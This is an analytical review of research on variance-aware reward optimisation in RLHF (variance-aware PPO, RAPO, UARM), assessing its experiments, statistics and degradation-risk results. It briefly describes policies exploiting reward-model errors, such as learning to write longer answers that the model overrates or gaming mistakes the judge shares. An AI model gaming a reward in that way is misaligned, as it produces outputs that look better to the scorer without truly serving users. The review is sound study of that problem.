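In a repeat with 100 policies per method, the order of risk reversed. The reference mean was 0.15. The variance-aware policies had a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.016, and the vanilla policies had a mean of 0.43 and a variance of 0.038. The same approximation gives a risk of about 2% for the variance-aware policies and 8% for the vanilla policies. The variance-aware policies therefore gave up 80% of the vanilla policies' average gain in the first experiment and 7% in the second.

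The preprint doesn't explain this change. The variance-aware mean rose by 0.19 between the two experiments, which is more than three standard errors even if all the policies trained on one head count as a single observation. Measurements were also noisier in the repeat, where the variance across repeated evaluations of the unchanged GPT-2 model was 0.012, up from 0.002 in the first experiment. The higher figure is three quarters of the variance among the variance-aware policies. The first experiment's difference in risk is also small, about five policies out of 40.

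Banerjee and Gopalan tuned the penalty coefficients, 0.2 for vanilla and 0.05 for variance-aware, until both methods ended at a KL divergence of about 1.2 to 1.4 from GPT-2. The lower mean in the first experiment is therefore not due to a policy staying closer to GPT-2.

### How much reward should caution cost?

The theory behind the method gives a rough answer. Suppose both methods take a small step of the same length, there are many responses, and the errors are independent, with variances unrelated to the true rewards. If the estimates are almost exact, the vanilla policy moves in the best direction, and the variance-aware policy earns only a fraction of its gain, equal to

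mean(1/σ²) / √mean(1/σ⁴).

If noise dominates the estimates, the variance-aware policy earns more than the vanilla one, by the same factor as its signal-to-noise ratio improves.

The 2024 preprint reports variances between 3 and 14 for its reward heads. If they are spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, caution should reduce the average gain by at most 8% and might raise the signal-to-noise ratio by 10%. That increase would lower a degradation risk of 27% to 25%.

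The differences in the first GPT-2 experiment are far larger, with a fifth of the variance and a fifth of the gain. Training also used the standard deviation, which differs less between responses than the variance, so the predicted effect is even smaller. Constants that a head adds to all its scores may hide larger differences in the variances that matter. Even so, unequal variances probably aren't the main reason for these results, and the changed penalty may have affected PPO's training in other ways.

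### Eighty policies per method

For the July 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies per method in each of seven settings. GPT-2 again learned from the Gemma heads. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, two other open language models, learned from scores by Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers prompted the scoring models to speak for a diverse population and rate a text's aesthetic value with an interval [a, b] between 1 and 100, making it wider where people would disagree more. The training reward was a random number from the interval, with a variance of (b − a)²/12.

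| Policy | Source of scores | Mean reward, vanilla | Mean reward, variance-aware | Risk, vanilla | Risk, variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Gemma heads | 0.31 | 0.34 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 | 29.25 | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 | 33.06 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97 | 45.98 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37 | 28.36 | 29% | 24% |
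| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12 | 32.13 | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01 | 46.00 | 29% | 24% |

The variance-aware policies have lower risk in every row, and the vanilla policies' rewards have 2.5 to 9 times the variance. Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven differences in risk are significant (p < 0.05). But with 80 policies per method, their test gives p-values of about 0.19 for 41% against 48% and about 0.24 for each of the two comparisons of 24% with 29%, instead of the 0.028, 0.038 and 0.042 printed in the paper. The other four differences remain significant.

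They also find no significant difference between the two methods' mean rewards, but the policies improved so little that the tests could easily miss a loss of reward from caution. If the rewards are normally distributed, the means, variances and risks imply average gains of only 0.02 to 0.22 points on the 100-point scale. For Mistral with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the gain is at most about 0.05 points and the difference between the two means has a 95% margin of error of 0.09 points, so caution could have removed the entire gain without producing a significant difference.

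In the six settings with prompted scores, the paper defines the true reward as the midpoint of the interval, (a + b)/2. The estimates are therefore right on average, and the optimiser is given their exact variance. A real reward model may meet neither condition. Its errors also follow patterns, so if it overrates long answers, it does so every time, and the policy can learn to write longer ones. Random draws from an interval contain no such pattern, so much of the noise averages out over a training run.

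The GPT-2 setting has a different limitation. The July 2025 paper uses the average score of the ten heads as the reward, so all 80 runs share the same reward function. The trained policies therefore differ because of randomness in training, whereas the theorem concerns randomness in the reward model. The 2024 experiment is closer to the theorem in this respect because it uses a separate head for each group of runs.

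The two methods also differ in the strength of their KL penalty. In the printed algorithm, the penalty coefficient is 1 for vanilla PPO and σ² for the variance-aware version, which is 33 for an interval 20 points wide. A stronger penalty could by itself make training steadier. Vanilla runs with a constant coefficient of similar size would show how much the variance weighting adds.

Banerjee and colleagues also varied the maximum score for Qwen with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a maximum of 100, the variance of the vanilla policies' rewards was 4.5 times that of the variance-aware policies' rewards. With a maximum of 10, it was 1.8 times. They attribute the smaller ratio to smaller differences between the variances on the narrower scale, as the theory predicts. But the narrower scale also weakens the variance-aware penalty, whose largest possible coefficient falls from about 817 to 6.75, so the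 experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### RAPO in practice

In the revision, Banerjee and Gopalan test RAPO, which replaces the reward with the centred score S(y) = (R(y) − c)/σ²(y). The current policy generates responses, and an ensemble of twenty reward heads scores them. One head supplies the reward R, and the variance across the other nineteen gives σ². Leaving the first head out of the variance keeps its errors from affecting the weight of its own score.

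The training program then rescales the scores S to match the overall size of the centred rewards and passes them to PPO with the usual KL penalty. Without the rescaling, RAPO and vanilla PPO would balance score against penalty differently. Rescaling makes the comparison fairer than changing the coefficient from 1 to σ².

The method that the revision proves optimal doesn't work numerically for whole responses, so RAPO instead combines S with the ordinary KL penalty. For a small step, this penalty scales each response's change in probability by its probability under the reference policy, π₀. In the revision's bandit simulations, a similar dependence on π₀ removed most of the benefit when π₀ was very uneven. RAPO also ignores correlations and uses one value of c for a whole batch of prompts. The experiments therefore test whether the new score helps PPO, and a good result doesn't confirm the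 theorem.

### Sixteen candidates per prompt

Banerjee and Gopalan tested the exact method on real responses by limiting the choice to 16 candidates for each of 512 prompts. Qwen2.5-0.5B generated the candidates, and no training took place. They solved the optimisation exactly for each prompt with each of the twenty heads, which made 10,240 problems per method, and used steps small enough for the theorem to apply. As the true reward, they used the score of a separate reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and human preferences.

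The candidates' log-probabilities differed so much that the original reference policy would have put almost all its weight on one response. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore flattened it so that the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability was the same chosen value for every prompt. The test thus uses real rewards and real disagreement between heads, but an artificial reference policy.

The revision reports that the variances differ little between real candidates. The covariance-weighted method therefore has little variation to use. In the bandit simulations, by contrast, the largest variance was usually up to 50 times the smallest.

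The candidate tests also measure a different risk from the training experiments. Each failure in them concerns a single prompt, and the risk per prompt doesn't determine the risk of a policy that answers many prompts. Suppose the gain on each prompt has a 40% chance of being negative. If the gains are normal and independent across prompts, the average gain over 128 prompts has only about a 0.2% chance of being negative. If every prompt shares the same error, the chance stays at 40%.

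### Training Pythia and Qwen

In the training experiments, Banerjee and Gopalan used PPO to train two larger models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, on individual reward heads with several KL targets. They evaluated each policy every 250 steps on the same 128 held-out prompts. For each trust-region radius, they took a run's last checkpoint within that KL divergence and counted it as a failure if its AlpacaFarm score was no higher than the reference policy's.

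On Qwen, RAPO had a much lower degradation risk than either alternative:

| Radius (KL) | Vanilla | UWO, λ = 0.1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 46.2% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 55.3% | 53.5% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

On Pythia, RAPO's advantage appears mainly at large radii. UWO barely differs from vanilla PPO, but the experiments use only one value of λ, so they don't show how well a tuned version would do.

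The number of Qwen samples is unclear. The revision's text gives 20, or 18 at the smallest radius, but its breakdown by KL target totals between 60 and 69. The printed percentages fit neither count well, but all are consistent with fractions of 600. Even with only 20 independent samples, the gap at the largest radius would be about five standard errors. The gap at the smallest radius would be only 1.7 standard errors, although a paired comparison of the same heads could be more precise.

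At the smallest radius, vanilla PPO's risk rose from 27.7% with an ensemble of twenty heads to 48.2% with five. This unexplained rise is a further reason for caution at that radius, and it is as large as the gap between vanilla PPO and RAPO with twenty heads. RAPO still had the lowest risk at every radius and ensemble size.

### Why RAPO's advantage is so large

Vanilla PPO's results on Qwen are inconsistent with the theorem's assumptions. If the estimates are right on average and the step is small, the vanilla policy moves on average towards responses with a higher true reward, so its degradation risk is below 50% and doesn't depend on the step size. On Qwen the risk rises to 64% as the radius grows, so the heads must share errors, the steps must be too large for the theory, or both.

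The theorem also gives little reason to expect such a large improvement when the variances differ as little as they did among the real candidates. Those candidates came from a smaller Qwen model, so the variances may differ more in the training experiments. But the theorem's mechanism alone can't explain why RAPO's risk stays near 5% while vanilla PPO fails most of the time.

One possible explanation is that the heads' scores differ most on responses that all the heads tend to overrate. Dividing by the variance would then reduce some of the harm from shared errors. Another is that PPO benefits from centred rewards, which RAPO produces by subtracting c, while the vanilla runs use the raw scores. PPO normally learns a baseline that should remove a constant over time, but it may do so imperfectly. A comparison with centred rewards that aren't divided by the variance would show how much centring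 contributes.

The reward heads in this experiment were also weak. Banerjee and Gopalan trained them on about 9,200 human comparisons from AlpacaFarm. On 485 held-out pairs, the heads chose the preferred response only 58.6% of the time on average. Their average loss was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both responses a 50% chance. Vanilla PPO can easily make the policy worse when it optimises such inaccurate rewards. With a better reward model, RAPO might have a smaller advantage over vanilla PPO.

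The judge is a reward model too. It also comes from AlpacaFarm, so it was probably trained on similar human comparisons. If so, it may share some of the heads' mistakes, such as scoring a certain length or style too highly, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake would appear to improve. Having people compare the policy's responses with the reference policy's would be a stronger test.

### What the revision leaves out

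The revision reports only how often the policies failed, although its experiments also recorded each policy's average reward and KL divergence. Failure rates don't show how much reward RAPO gives up, if any, because a gain of 0.01 and a gain of 1 both count as successes. If vanilla PPO gains a lot in its successful runs, some developers might accept its higher risk.

A low risk suggests that RAPO's policies moved in a useful direction, because a policy that had hardly changed would score above and below the reference about equally often through random variation in its responses. However, the reference policy's score comes from a single pass over the 128 prompts. If that score happened to be too low, every method would look safer than it is, although the same error applies to all of them.

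The radius doesn't show how far the policies moved either. A run that never exceeds a KL divergence of 1 contributes the same final checkpoint at radii 1, 2, 4 and 8. In the revision's breakdown for Qwen, 20 of the 69 samples at radius 8 come from runs with a KL target of 0.5. On Pythia, 35 of the 76 samples at that radius come from runs with targets of 0.25 or 0.5. RAPO's policies may also have stayed closer to the reference than the vanilla policies at the same nominal radius. Average rewards and actual distances for each method would show whether they did.

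### Giving uncertain responses less weight within a group

Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), the June 2026 method of Pan and colleagues, also uses its calibrated intervals to weight responses during training. It modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages a response.

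UARM first estimates how much of the variance in the group's scores is real. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the scores and calls the remainder the signal variance, s². With σᵢ² as the noise variance of response i and μ as the group's average score, the new advantage is

[s² / (s² + σᵢ²)] · (rᵢ − μ) / s.

The first factor is close to one for a reliable score and close to zero for a very uncertain one.

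Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A helpful response scores 8, while a long, repetitive one wrongly scores 20. The group average is 9, so GRPO gives the helpful response an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66. If the repetitive response has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have a variance of 1, UARM lowers the repetitive response's advantage to about +0.40. But the helpful response's advantage also falls, to about −0.22, because UARM still compares it with the ordinary average of 9, which the unreliable score has inflated.

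RAPO's variance-weighted average would avoid this error. With the same noise variances, c is about 5.4, so the helpful response scores +2.6 and the repetitive one +0.15. However, this calculation uses several responses to one prompt, while RAPO's experiments pooled responses to different prompts.

UARM's effect on trained policies is still unknown because the published experiments test only its predictions of ratings. They do not measure degradation risk or a policy's average reward. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work.
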